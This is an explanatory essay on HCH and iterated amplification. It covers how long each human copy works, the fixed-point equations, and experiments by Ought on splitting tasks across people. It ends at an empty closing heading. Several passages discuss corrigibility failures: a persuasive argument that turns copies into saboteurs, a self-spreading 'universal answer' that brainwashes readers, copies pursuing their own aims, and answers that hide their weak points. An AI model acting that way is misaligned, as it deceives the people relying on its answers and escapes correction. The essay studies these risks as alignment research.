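# Specifying the human in HCH: time per call, instructions and choice of person

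## HCH and what it leaves open about the human

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a theoretical model from AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what their users want. In the model, a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. Nobody intends to build HCH, but researchers use it as an ideal to compare real systems against. If the goal is for an AI system to answer questions as a particular person would after far more thought than one person can manage, HCH is a way to state precisely what those answers are.

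Alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the idea of HCH in January 2016, and the forum LessWrong reposted it in 2018 as *Humans Consulting HCH*. Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer any question if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano had earlier worked with a similar notion of "considered judgment". He thought HCH was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Beth Barnes explained the idea more plainly on the podcast AXRP in 2021. She described a good answer as what a human would say if they thought more and had more resources, and said one way to set that up is to give the human copies to answer subquestions.

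The copies form a tree. Each position in it, where one copy receives a question and returns an answer, is a node, and one use of a node is a call. Christiano's definition settles how the nodes connect. About Hugh himself it settles almost nothing: not how long he works on a call, nor whether he follows rules, nor what he may read, nor who he is. (Shimi, in *Epistemology of HCH*, notes that people now call this version weak HCH, because Christiano later extended it to a "strong" one. The questions about the human are the same for both.)

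### One question on three levels

Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a public transit system. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sketch how this question might break into smaller ones. The answers below are invented.

Hugh, at the top, receives the question "Which design is better?" He can't judge that in one go, so he writes three subquestions: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. Each subquestion goes to a separate copy of Hugh. The literature calls this decomposition, which means splitting a question into parts whose answers can be put back together.

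The copy asked about cost splits the question again, into construction, maintenance, and costs that don't show up in a budget, such as streets closed during the works. On the third level, a copy receives only the question "What will each design cost to build?" He looks up a few comparable projects, adjusts for the differences, and replies that design A is about a fifth cheaper, which ends his call. Two other copies on his level report that A would cost more to maintain and that the disruption would be about equal. The copy on the second level weighs money spent soon against money spent in twenty years and replies that A is slightly cheaper overall. Hugh, at the top, reads this alongside the other two replies, which say that B serves more people and that A depends on a risky tunnel, and he answers "B".

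Nobody in this tree considered the whole problem in detail. Hugh at the top never saw the comparable projects, and the copy who did had no need to know that the choice between designs involved anything besides cost. Two of the steps also required value judgments, about how much a saving in twenty years is worth today and how many extra passengers justify a higher price, and Hugh's values determined both answers.

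### Why the person matters for a system nobody will build

Iterated amplification connects HCH to real AI systems. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei propose this training method for tasks that no human can demonstrate or judge. A person H receives a question, writes subquestions, hands them to copies of the current model X, and composes an answer from the replies. H and the copies form a team, written Amplifyᴴ(X). X is trained to reproduce the team's answers, the improved X replaces the old one in the team, and the process repeats. At the start X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone, and X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then break slightly harder questions into pieces that X already handles, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, the result approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H". The finished model answers directly, since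 the decomposition is used only to produce training data.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines the limit more exactly. HCH is the fixed point of amplification, where imitating the team no longer changes the model, and training reaches it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. Any actual system will stop short of HCH, but training still pushes towards it, and Hubinger expects HCH's alignment to depend "heavily on the specific humans used" and on the policy they carry out. This is because the method has no external score. The way H splits questions and combines replies is the only standard for a good answer, so H's blind spots also enter the training signal.

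The experiments in the 2018 paper do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks, as the paper acknowledges. They trained models on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and the models learned almost as fast as models trained on the true answers. But a hand-coded algorithm took the place of H, and it was called between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists as an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed at all.

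### A family of models

In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth observed that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, which he writes as subscripts: the human h and the time t that each human has to think. Even as a thought experiment, this requires endless copies of h, and time must stand still for each copy until the subtree below it has replied. Harth thought it unclear whether any person exists for whom the tree, at one hour per call, would answer questions at a superintelligent level. That depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis, roughly the claim that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, mostly independent pieces.

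Two parameters are too few for the choices that matter. The notation here therefore goes beyond Harth's, and neither he nor Christiano uses it. Let a node be a function

N(h, t, i, r)

of the person h, the time budget t, the instructions i and the permitted reading r. Instructions can range from none at all, through a written manual, to a lookup table, which is a finite list that fixes the response to every permitted input and so makes the person superfluous at run time. Permitted reading can range from anything the copy can lay hands on to a few short messages.

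The transit example shows that all four matter. The copy who estimates construction costs can go through old contracts if he has a week, but has to guess if he has five minutes. A manual might require him to report how uncertain he is, which he may not think to do on his own. If he can read the builder's hundred-page proposal, he will know more, but the builder will also have more opportunity to persuade him. Depending on who is chosen, he may or may not have seen a construction budget before.

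The LessWrong user cousin_it suggested a bounded version of the tree in which each human thinks for one day and asks ten questions, with ten levels. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ calls, or a little over 1.1 billion working days. These limits set the total amount of thinking but leave open what Hugh, the human doing it, is like.

### The questions have to get simpler

Richard Kennaway, another commenter, asked how the recursion stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfectly simulated Hugh does the same, and so on. The commenter Vaniver agreed that if Hugh passes the question on unchanged, he creates an infinite series of simulations in which no work gets done. Work does get done if Hugh answers what he can and splits up questions that are too complicated. He can pass down a record of how the question reached him, so that a copy notices if A depends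 on B, B on C, and C on A. He can also reply that he made no progress.

The point can be put exactly. Write A(q) for the answer that the whole tree gives to question q, and N(q, A) for what a node writes when it receives q and may consult A. Then HCH is any A that satisfies

A(q) = N(q, A) for every question q.

If every question has a whole-number size, and a node asks only subquestions smaller than the question it received, there is exactly one solution. Questions of size 0 allow no consultation, so the node alone fixes their answers. Questions of size 1 draw only on those answers, so their answers are fixed too, and so on upwards. If Hugh's answers vary by chance, the same argument fixes their probabilities. Without the size condition, there may not be exactly one solution. For example, if Hugh always relays the question unchanged, the equation is A(q) = A(q), which every possible set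 of answers satisfies.

Some of the surplus solutions are unpleasant. Cousin_it gave the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. If every copy consults the machine first, each can return this message because the copy below did, even though no copy came up with it. Christiano agreed that specifying the human does not specify HCH when the chain of questions has no bottom, and said that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out. Shrinking questions rule out a message with no origin, because the copies at the bottom consult nobody. But a copy could still think of such a message himself or receive a question that already contains one.

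So even the freest version of HCH needs one rule, that Hugh ask only smaller questions, and it is not obvious what "smaller" means for a question about transit policy. In a later post, *universality and security amplification*, Christiano assumes a measure of complexity under which every question breaks into simpler ones until only "foundational" questions remain. He offers a candidate for the measure but says it can't be the right one. A working system may also not need every question to be smaller than the one before. In the network puzzle of Christiano and colleagues, the hand-coded algorithm looks for the first step on a path by asking that same question again and comparing the reply with another candidate, yet training succeeded. But the algorithm could also check facts about the network and receive the true answer every time, which presumably kept bad solutions out, and Hugh has no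 such check for questions of value. *Epistemology of HCH* describes Abram Demski's formal treatment of the self-reference, which models HCH as an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to that same oracle. The human hardly figures in this model, so it is little help in choosing Hugh.

Kennaway's second doubt was that if Hugh hands down only smaller questions and does the rest himself, the tree just gives the answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. That seems right for a Hugh with unlimited time and a perfect memory. An actual Hugh has neither, and he could not do a billion days of work on his own, even slowly. The real difficulty concerns t, and it is whether those billion days can achieve anything when no copy has more than one of them.

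### The guarded human

Christiano ended his post with a trade-off that affects all the choices about the human. He considered systems that approximate HCH, for example by using a prediction algorithm in place of the perfect copies. At best, such a system would be as capable as the algorithm inside it and would also follow the human's enlightened judgment, but he did not know whether it could do both. He wrote that "the more guarded the human, the less capable the system", but the more likely the system is to reflect the human's interests. He left open whether a prudent human can have both.

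An open-minded copy who reads the tunnelling chapter in the builder's proposal learns some geology that he lacked, while a guarded copy, who disregards every argument he can't check, ignores the geology along with the sales talk. Christiano discusses this caution in terms of the human, but a designer can produce it through the other inputs, with a manual that forbids certain inferences or a limit that keeps the chapter from reaching the copy.

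In what follows, competence means the difficulty of the questions that the whole tree can answer well. The most one could ask of a kind of node is that it be universal, meaning that enough such nodes, suitably arranged, can reach any level of ability. Safety means that the tree's answers keep serving the person who asked, whatever the question and however large the tree.

The safety of a single node depends on whether the copy is corrigible. Christiano's 2017 post *Corrigibility* uses the word broadly, for an AI system that helps people notice and correct their mistakes, stay informed, and keep control of what they own. For someone communicating by text, it means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. Corrigibility does not require perfect values, because a corrigible helper who has misunderstood what you want would still want you to correct him.

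A copy can stop being corrigible in two ways, and the remedies differ. The first is a lapse, a chance failure that other copies given the same question would not share. Christiano supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, which would mean about 1,100 lapses in cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion days. Because lapses are independent, several copies can check one another, and Christiano hopes to reduce the rate to one day in a billion, or about one lapse in the tree. The second is an attack, an input that reliably makes the person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that he ought to sabotage the work. Using more copies doesn't help against an attack because, as Christiano points out, showing the argument to ten copies of him would produce ten saboteurs.

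Even if every copy stays corrigible, the tree as a whole may not. In Christiano's example, one copy asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question looks harmless, but together they make the tree maximise a fixed description of what somebody wants, which is no longer the same as helping that person or accepting correction from them. Christiano writes that to avoid this, Hugh has to do something other than just "being sensible". He must understand which kinds of optimisation cause the problem and avoid them. Christiano thought it conceivable that an existing person could manage this if they were paranoid enough, but he was counting on further theoretical progress.

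## How long each call lasts

Christiano worked out the notion of considered judgment before he wrote about HCH. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a person has "a few days" to work on a question Q by ordinary means, such as writing programs, running an experiment or consulting a friend. They can also put any other question to an oracle, which immediately replies with their considered judgment about it, meaning whatever they would have written after spending the same few days on that question instead. Christiano pictures "the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question each time.

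Let J(Q) be the oracle's answer to Q, and let Rᴶ(Q) be what the person writes at the end of the few days if J is the oracle. J reflects the person's considered judgment when

J(Q) = Rᴶ(Q) for every question Q.

This is the HCH equation in different notation, with the time budget included in R. Someone who gets two hours rather than two days writes different answers, so the equation has different solutions. Christiano assumes that every question and answer fits in a one-gigabyte file, so there are only finitely many of them. If answers can be random, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one solution exists, but not that any solution is good.

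Christiano allows days because he wouldn't trust his own answers if he had only seconds. He compares himself with a four-year-old asked about political economy, who would gain nothing from an oracle that answers questions. An adult knows to ask it "How should I approach this question?", but needs time to understand the reply and act on it. By this reasoning, a call must last more than a few seconds, but an hour might be enough. A few days also give the person time to collect facts, since no amount of reflection gives the exact weight of Mars without data. Christiano doubts that collecting facts during the call matters much, because a machine that asks "What should I do?" can be told to run an experiment.

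The later proposals, in the comments on Christiano's HCH post, were for shorter calls. Each call lasts a day in cousin_it's bounded tree and an hour in Harth's question about superintelligence. Neither commenter explained why he chose that length.

Short calls make it more practical to train a real system. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a prediction algorithm serves as the oracle, but a real person still answers about one question in a hundred to give it training examples, each of which takes a full call. In the 2018 experiments with amplification, the hand-coded stand-in for the person had to answer at least 6,000 times per puzzle. At 250 working days a year, a real person would need 48 years to do this with two working days per call, three years with an hour per call, and about nine months with 15 minutes per call.

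### From no calculus to general relativity

Cousin_it asked for the hardest problem his bounded tree could solve. The tree's 1.1 billion one-day calls add up to about 3 million years of work for one person working every day. For comparison, a thousand people working from Newton's *Principia* in 1687 until general relativity in 1915 would put in 228,000 years.

Christiano replied that it depends on the human, but that he thought such a tree would be roughly capable of going from no calculus to general relativity if the copies may use pointers. He acknowledged that most people are less optimistic. A pointer is a short label for a text stored elsewhere. With pointers, a copy can pass on a fifty-page derivation without reading it, and a copy further down can open just the page he needs.

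Cousin_it was unsure how much of this optimism to share, because one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. He asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano did not reply in that thread, so the estimate has no worked example to support it.

If a day has eight working hours and a copy on one of the upper nine levels asks ten subquestions, he has 48 minutes for each, including the time to write it, read the reply and think about it. The tenth level has a billion copies, 90 per cent of the tree, and they have nobody to ask. Each of them arrives knowing no calculus and works alone for a day on whatever the message contains.

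If the questions at the bottom require calculus, cousin_it's objection seems decisive. For Christiano's guess to hold, the copies higher up have to break the search for a theory of gravity into tasks that don't require calculus, such as checking one line of algebra or testing whether a rule for slopes that worked on ten curves also works on an eleventh. A mathematician could perhaps list such tasks, but the copies who have to do it aren't mathematicians either, and they also have one day each.

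Exhaustive search doesn't get around the limit on what a person can learn in a day. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a way to find the best proposal of any kind. The person splits all possible proposals into two groups, finds the best of each group by the same method, and compares the two winners. The split can be as crude as sorting proposals by their first letter. Christiano expects that a person with the oracle could arrive at a physical theory as good as today's by going through all possible theories. However, that oracle has no limit on levels, while cousin_it's tree does. If the billion copies at the bottom of the tree each examine one candidate, they can cover every string of six letters, but not every string of seven. Examining a hundred candidates each in their day would add only one letter. The copies therefore have to be good at choosing what to examine, so it still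 matters what a person can learn in a day.

The tree allows long trains of thought. If every copy sends off his ten subquestions at once, the whole tree takes ten days. If every copy waits for one reply before writing the next subquestion, only one person works at a time, and the tree takes the full 3 million years. The last subquestion can then draw on all the earlier work, but only on the parts somebody wrote down. I think most of the doubt about calculus comes from this limit.

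Someone fluent in calculus often sees that a substitution will work without being able to explain how they know, and that kind of knowledge is lost when the call ends.

### The cost of reading in

Every copy starts with no memory of the other calls, so he first has to work out what the question is about. Suppose this takes ten minutes, whatever the length of the call. A job that needs 40 hours of useful work then requires the following.

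| Length of call | Useful minutes per call | Calls needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 470 | 6 (the last one cut short) | 41 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 120 | 60 |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 480 | 120 |
| 12 minutes | 2 | 1,200 | 240 |

If a call lasts t hours and the person spends the first s hours reading in, U hours of useful work take about U · t/(t − s) hours in total. This total barely changes as calls shorten from a day to an hour, then rises steeply as t approaches s.

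As a thought experiment, HCH has unlimited free labour, and its defenders point out that nobody designed it to be efficient, so tripling the hours is no great loss. But a ten-minute call achieves nothing, however many copies there are. The important question is whether any indispensable step takes longer to understand than a call lasts. Smaller questions often require less reading. The copy who estimated the construction costs of a transit line had to read only one sentence. A contract clause that refers to twenty others is harder to reduce, although a copy could ask other copies to summarise them.

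Asking subquestions also takes time. If a copy needs ten minutes for reading in and another five to write each subquestion and digest the reply, a 15-minute call allows only one subquestion. The tree is then a chain, and no copy can compare two replies. A 20-minute call allows two subquestions, and an hour allows ten.

With fewer subquestions per call, the tree also needs more levels. Reaching a billion copies at the bottom takes nine rounds of splitting if each copy asks ten subquestions, and thirty if each asks two. If each copy that reports upwards has a one in fifty chance of leaving out the decisive point, the point has an 83 per cent chance of surviving nine reports, but only a 55 per cent chance of surviving thirty. Pointers help if somebody higher up realises which document to open.

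### Many short thinkers and one long one

Ajeya Cotra, John Wentworth and Rohin Shah argued about this in the comments on Cotra's proposal for training language models on tasks where the models may know more than the people judging them. Wentworth compared the problem to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what he wants and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them together. Shah suggested letting the owner think for a long time, since he might do as well as the expert after a year of studying the relevant law. That is impractical, but Shah saw it as a hope behind iterated amplification.

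Wentworth objected that amplification adds people and doesn't give any one person more time. Shah conceded that he had been speaking loosely. He hoped that a team of, say, 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner could draft the contract as well as an expert.

Cotra explained the intuition with the example of buying a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and compare the neighbourhoods on dozens of features, such as safety, price and walkability. With enough time, she would research all of this herself. With many clones, she could have each one examine one feature of one neighbourhood. Other clones would combine these reports into a judgment of each neighbourhood, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

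Rating 30 features in each of 30 neighbourhoods in 300 cities takes 270,000 small judgments. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about 34 working years, so it helps to divide the work among clones. The method works because the clone who looks up crime figures doesn't have to know the price of a square foot. It works less well for what a buyer learns along the way. Someone who visits fifty neighbourhoods in person may discover that they don't care about restaurants, and will look at the fifty-first differently. A clone who makes the same discovery while rating restaurants has no obvious place to report it.

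Wentworth responded that this assumes "that problems factor". Cotra agreed, and said that in a scheme for alignment, the question of how good an AI system's proposed action is must break down into subquestions of manageable size. When she later described HCH as a way to replicate the effects of a human thinking for a long time, someone replied in the thread that it was "more like an infinite bureaucracy", in which underlings have underlings of their own and nobody thinks for long. She accepted that too, since her claim was about the results and she had never meant that any single person in HCH thinks for a long time.

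How much the comparison counts against HCH depends on why bureaucracies fail. In another discussion, a defender of HCH argued that they fail because subordinates have to do what the boss says, whereas in HCH the person who asked gets the reports back and makes up his own mind. Copies of one person also have little reason to mislead each other for personal gain. But Wentworth's examples don't depend on bad faith. He had seen that a product designer who can code does far better than a designer and a programmer working together, and he expected a customer who understands mortgages to do far better than one who relies on a well-meaning salesman. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that much of the loss happens in the messages between people, and HCH involves a great many messages.

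Shah then said that the argument for safety requires only that a large team of copies who aren't experts be as capable together as an expert. This is weaker than the slogan, since the team needn't resemble one person thinking for a long time, and Wentworth found it more sensible. Christiano wrote in the same thread that if all goes well, one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time, but that nobody knows whether all will go well. He added that it isn't clear what it means for a human to think for 10,000 years, and that one couldn't take such a person's alignment for granted either.

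The weaker claim still depends on the time budget. Chess, an example from *Implementing our considered judgment*, lies at one extreme. To find out whether White can win from a position, a copy lists White's possible moves and asks whether White can win after each one, with Black to play. If any answer is "yes", White can win. The position contains everything the copy needs to know, and the rules take minutes to learn, so short calls would be enough, given enough levels and some care with games that repeat positions. Wentworth's contract is much closer to the other extreme. Only experiments with people can show where most questions lie between the two.

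### Expected lapses

A person has less time to go wrong in 15 minutes than in a day, but shorter calls mean the tree needs more of them. Christiano supposes that a person might lapse on one day in a million. If the risk is the same in every working hour, cutting each eight-hour day into 32 calls of 15 minutes divides the risk per call by 32 and multiplies the number of calls by 32. Ignoring the time spent reading in, cousin_it's tree would still have about 1,100 lapses. With that time included, 15-minute calls take almost three times as many hours to do the same useful work, so the tree has about 3,300 lapses.

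Shorter calls reduce lapses only if the risk grows during a call. Suppose the rate is a at the start and rises by b every hour. The average rate over a call of length t is then a + bt/2, and the expected number of lapses in U hours of useful work is

U · t/(t − s) · (a + bt/2).

The first factor after U favours long calls and the second favours short ones. The expression is smallest at

t = s + √(s² + 2as/b).

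For example, if reading in takes ten minutes and the risk doubles after four hours, the best call length is 80 minutes. Compared with 40 hours of work at the starting rate, calls of 80 minutes produce 1.3 times as many lapses, calls of eight hours 2.0 times as many, and calls of 15 minutes 3.1 times as many. Even if the risk starts at zero and grows from there, the best call is twice as long as the reading in. These rates are invented, as was Christiano's one in a million, but the formula shows that whenever reading in takes time, shorter calls stop being safer below some length.

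Longer calls might be riskier, most obviously because the human gets tired. They also leave more time for persuasion, since an argument that takes an hour to build up can't persuade him in 15 minutes. But a short attack fits into a short call, and a copy with five useful minutes may miss a flaw that he'd have found in an afternoon. Limiting what he reads keeps out long arguments more directly than limiting his time. An idea could also spread from call to call through the messages, without any single copy spending long on it.

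A copy might also come to pursue aims of his own. Vladimir Slepnev has pointed out that an idealized human might conclude that he is probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. The forum writer Wei Dai worried that such a person might selfishly serve his simulated self instead of the real one outside. A longer call gives the copy more time to reach such conclusions and act on them. But if Hugh knew about the arrangement before he was copied, he may have already reached these conclusions, and every call would start with them.

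### Time to reflect

Besides creating the dangers above, extra time lets a person notice mistakes. Wei Dai had listed moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms built into humans. cousin_it took the opposite view, that reflection is the unsafe part and instinct is the check. A person may conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people, yet feel instinctively that this is wrong. Wei Dai answered that our instincts come from a narrow range of situations and can't be trusted outside it. He gave the example of a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident, and asked whether you may shut it down if you save it first or if another copy is running elsewhere. He later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other.

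If that is right, a call should last long enough for both. But giving each copy more time isn't enough, because a tree can develop a grand theory over thousands of calls, with each copy handling one harmless-looking step and none having a gut reaction to the conclusion. At least one copy has to see a plain statement of what the theory recommends, and have enough time to notice if it finds the recommendation appalling.

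Short calls are easier for other copies to check. A lapse spoils less work, and repeating the call takes less time. Christiano's safeguards in *Implementing our considered judgment* include asking before each action whether it could introduce an error, running the same comparison in different ways, and splitting work across more questions instead of settling a large issue in one sitting. He means this as a way to go very slowly, so the whole tree takes more time even though each piece is smaller.

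Checking itself can go wrong, and Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability e, and a checker corrects a wrong answer with probability c but spoils a right one with probability d. The check helps only if

(1 − e) · d < e · c.

If 5 per cent of answers are wrong and a checker corrects half of those but spoils 1 per cent of the right ones, the error rate falls to about 3.5 per cent. If rushing makes him spoil 3 per cent, it rises to about 5.4 per cent. A checker also needs time to read the background, so a time limit that keeps answers short enough to check can leave too little time to check them properly. Christiano's intuition is that careful people can remove errors faster than they introduce them, but he doesn't say how much time this takes.

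### A copy that stays sane for an hour

If the copies are imperfect, designers may not be free to choose the time budget. Wei Dai's own proposal for an idealized human was a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. The emulation would have other people for company and would be protected from powerful manipulators. Such a person could think for a long time, and would therefore need these surroundings.

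One commenter on his post read the term differently, writing that an idealized human is usually worse in itself than a real one. It may rest on slightly inaccurate predictions of what a person would do, or it "may only remain sane for an hour of continuous operation". But it can be used where no real human could, as in an infinite HCH. A tree could use such copies by starting each call from the same sane state and ending it within the hour. Harth's one-hour budget would then be an upper limit, and anything that takes a person longer to understand would have to be split into pieces.

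The commenter thought the limit might be temporary. If the models and their surroundings were good enough, they could help build more accurate models of humans, so that the first models' errors wouldn't affect the eventual outcome. Calls would then be limited to an hour only in the first tree.

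## Experiments with short turns

The loss from keeping a tree's calls short depends on how long people take to understand a question, which can't be found from the formula for reading in. The research non-profit Ought tried to learn something about this time by splitting questions among real people. Ought (2018) reports seven hour-long online sessions with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. A web app showed each person one workspace at a time, with a question and room for subquestions and an answer. A workspace is close to a node, except that different people fill the nodes instead of copies of one person. In all but the last session, a visit to a workspace generally lasted 90 seconds.

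Ought estimates that one person needs five to ten minutes to answer such a question. When groups split up the same question, it took at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long, so they finished only a few of the questions they attempted. By the formula for reading in, a factor of twelve at 90 seconds per call means about 82 seconds of reading in and eight of progress. The real overhead also included writing subquestions, so this doesn't measure s, but it suggests that 90 seconds was barely long enough for a call to make any progress.

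Ought's staff felt confident that the same people could learn to answer the questions reliably by decomposition with more practice and more total time. They suspected that the frantic pace had made the task harder than necessary. For later sessions, they preferred to limit how much a person could read and write, for example to 400 characters per workspace.

### A relay of programmers

In autumn 2018 Ought also tried ten-minute turns. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how volunteers worked on Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that require some mathematics and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to somebody new to the puzzle. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total, started 40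 puzzles and solved four.

The success rate of four puzzles out of forty may partly reflect a lack of time. The 48 hours of work averaged 72 minutes per puzzle, about what a solo player might have needed, and fifteen of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer, which means 50 minutes at most. If people spend half of every turn catching up on earlier work, a puzzle that takes one person an hour takes a relay two hours, and the average puzzle got little more than half of that.

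The longest chain's failure is harder to excuse. Forty-one players worked for up to ten minutes each, nearly seven hours in all, on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program set a value wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped. A player had to understand both the problem and the code to find it, and adding more players would not have given any one of them more than ten minutes to do so.

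One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. In one puzzle about primes, someone had noted that the program needed a fast function to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

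The relay is weak evidence about HCH in either direction. No player could ask a subquestion and wait for the answer, and everyone inherited the whole document, so the players formed a chain rather than a tree. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles even working alone. It also took people several turns to learn to make the next player's work easier instead of trying to get as far as they could themselves. Nobody tried turns of 20 minutes or an hour on the same puzzles, so the results don't show how quickly the losses shrink as turns get longer. When asked about the larger scientific question, the organiser replied that there wasn't much to conclude, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have been the problem.

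Buck Shlegeris, who came up with the relay, had expected the slowdown to depend on the task. He guessed that ten-minute turns would less than double the work of building the visible part of an app, where the next step is usually obvious. But he doubted that any number of such turns would let him translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

### Would aligned copies do better?

John Wentworth drew a stronger conclusion in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), counting both the relay and the problems of real organisations as evidence against HCH and similar schemes. In his experience, a major limit on organisations is the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out whose contributions helped and whose did harm.

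Wei Dai questioned whether this carries over to HCH. In a company, everyone has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. Nearly all economic theories of why organisations waste effort assume that the members want different things, and without that assumption most of the waste disappears from the models. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth hadn't explained why aligned copies with free labour would still have the problems of real organisations.

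Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal and didn't try to game the credit, and that they still had many coordination problems. He thought that credit and prices matter at least as much for the information they carry as for the incentives they create. Another commenter described a shared house early in the COVID pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely, but they had trouble finding out how much their choices affected each other and spent hours each week negotiating which risks were acceptable. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, which ended most of the negotiating.

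Wei Dai accepted the example but replied that labour-intensive work needn't be a big problem when labour is free. Someone else suggested that HCH could devote 90 or 99 per cent of its effort to organising and checking itself. Wentworth objected that HCH would have to do that work too, and that the work looked about as hard as the alignment problem HCH was meant to solve. He also pointed out that people play down evidence against their own answers by reflex, without any selfish plan, and that copies would keep the habit. Answers that leave out their weak points may then be passed further up the tree than answers that include them.

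As far as anyone knows, none of the 41 players of the Pandigital puzzle had an interest in keeping the bug, and extra labour didn't remove it, which favours Wentworth's side of this dispute. But the players had no way to divide up the checking and delegate it. In a tree, one copy could have asked ten others what each line of the program was supposed to do and whether it did it. Wei Dai's free labour would help there only if some copy had enough time to write those ten questions, which requires understanding the program's design. The failure can therefore be explained without bad faith, because ten minutes was too short for the one step that required an overview.

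One commenter offered another defence of Ought's programme, saying that it had looked for experiments whose success would support a case for safety, not for experiments whose failure would refute factored cognition. On that view, even a clear failure by strangers working for ten minutes each would not show what well-prepared people could do in an hour.

### Small pieces without a clock

According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), breaking up tasks of any interesting complexity required extremely large trees. From March 2019 Ought therefore had participants judge which of two given answers was better instead of constructing answers themselves. A judge could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole text, a review of a music album. Two experts had read all of it, one honest and one trying to mislead. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question went to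 a new judge, who chose between the experts' replies in the same way.

These trees also grew, and one ran for more than two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, but did not reach a verdict. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. It had hoped that players would develop good ways of splitting questions, but found that their tactics mostly fitted the rules of this particular game.

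In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) made the task even smaller. Experts read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a short argument for the claim out of subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations against it. Each participant then saw one step of the argument, typically with 200 characters of support and 200 of rebuttal, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed. The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

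Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. After seeing the data, Ought chose a separate rule for each size of argument to combine the judgments while letting few false claims through. With these rules, the method classified 55 per cent of claims correctly from the claim alone, 65 per cent with one layer of quotations, and 69 per cent with subclaims as well. Calling every claim false would have been correct 51 per cent of the time. Under other reasonable rules, accuracy with the largest arguments fell to between 55 and 59 per cent. The difference between 65 and 69 per cent may be due to chance. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and knew the purpose of the experiment.

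Requiring every step to pass makes it hard for true claims to be accepted. The largest arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and only 10 of the 24 true claims passed. If steps fail independently, this means a sound step passed about 81 per cent of the time, which would seem good for a single call.

More time helps only if the message already contains what the person needs, so it would have done little for many of these judges. To support the claim that a film was about high-school activists, one argument quoted the reviewer calling them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer mentions elsewhere that one of them is a college graduate. A judge who sees only the quotations can study them for an hour and still be misled. Other judges had the relevant text but missed a gap between the subclaims and the conclusion, and they might have caught it with more time or practice.

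### Seconds against minutes

If people reach nearly the same answer in half a minute as after a day's work, short calls make answers only slightly worse. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people to compare quick judgments with slower ones. One task required rough estimation, such as judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Participants gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a final 180. In the other task, they judged whether an American politician's statement was true. They could use a search engine, and the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

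The "slow" judgments therefore came after about four minutes in one task and eight in the other, and participants could stop sooner. These judgments were more accurate on average than the fast ones, though by less than the researchers had hoped, and people who were confident early seldom changed their minds. Evans and his colleagues considered this a defect of their tasks and recommended ones that need more thought and research. The study compares seconds with minutes, so it can't show whether an hour is as good as a day.

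It also tested whether fast judgments can replace slow ones as training data, which matters for imitating long calls. On the estimation task, the best algorithm predicted a person's slow judgment with a mean squared error of 0.098, against 0.138 for always predicting 50 per cent. When the researchers hid all but about 3 per cent of the slow judgments in the training data, its error rose only to 0.114. For the political statements, the error rose from 0.123 to 0.127, but always predicting 50 per cent gave an error of only 0.137. The increases are small partly because of the experiment's design, since fast judgments can easily replace slow ones when the two hardly differ.

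### Language models with the steps laid out

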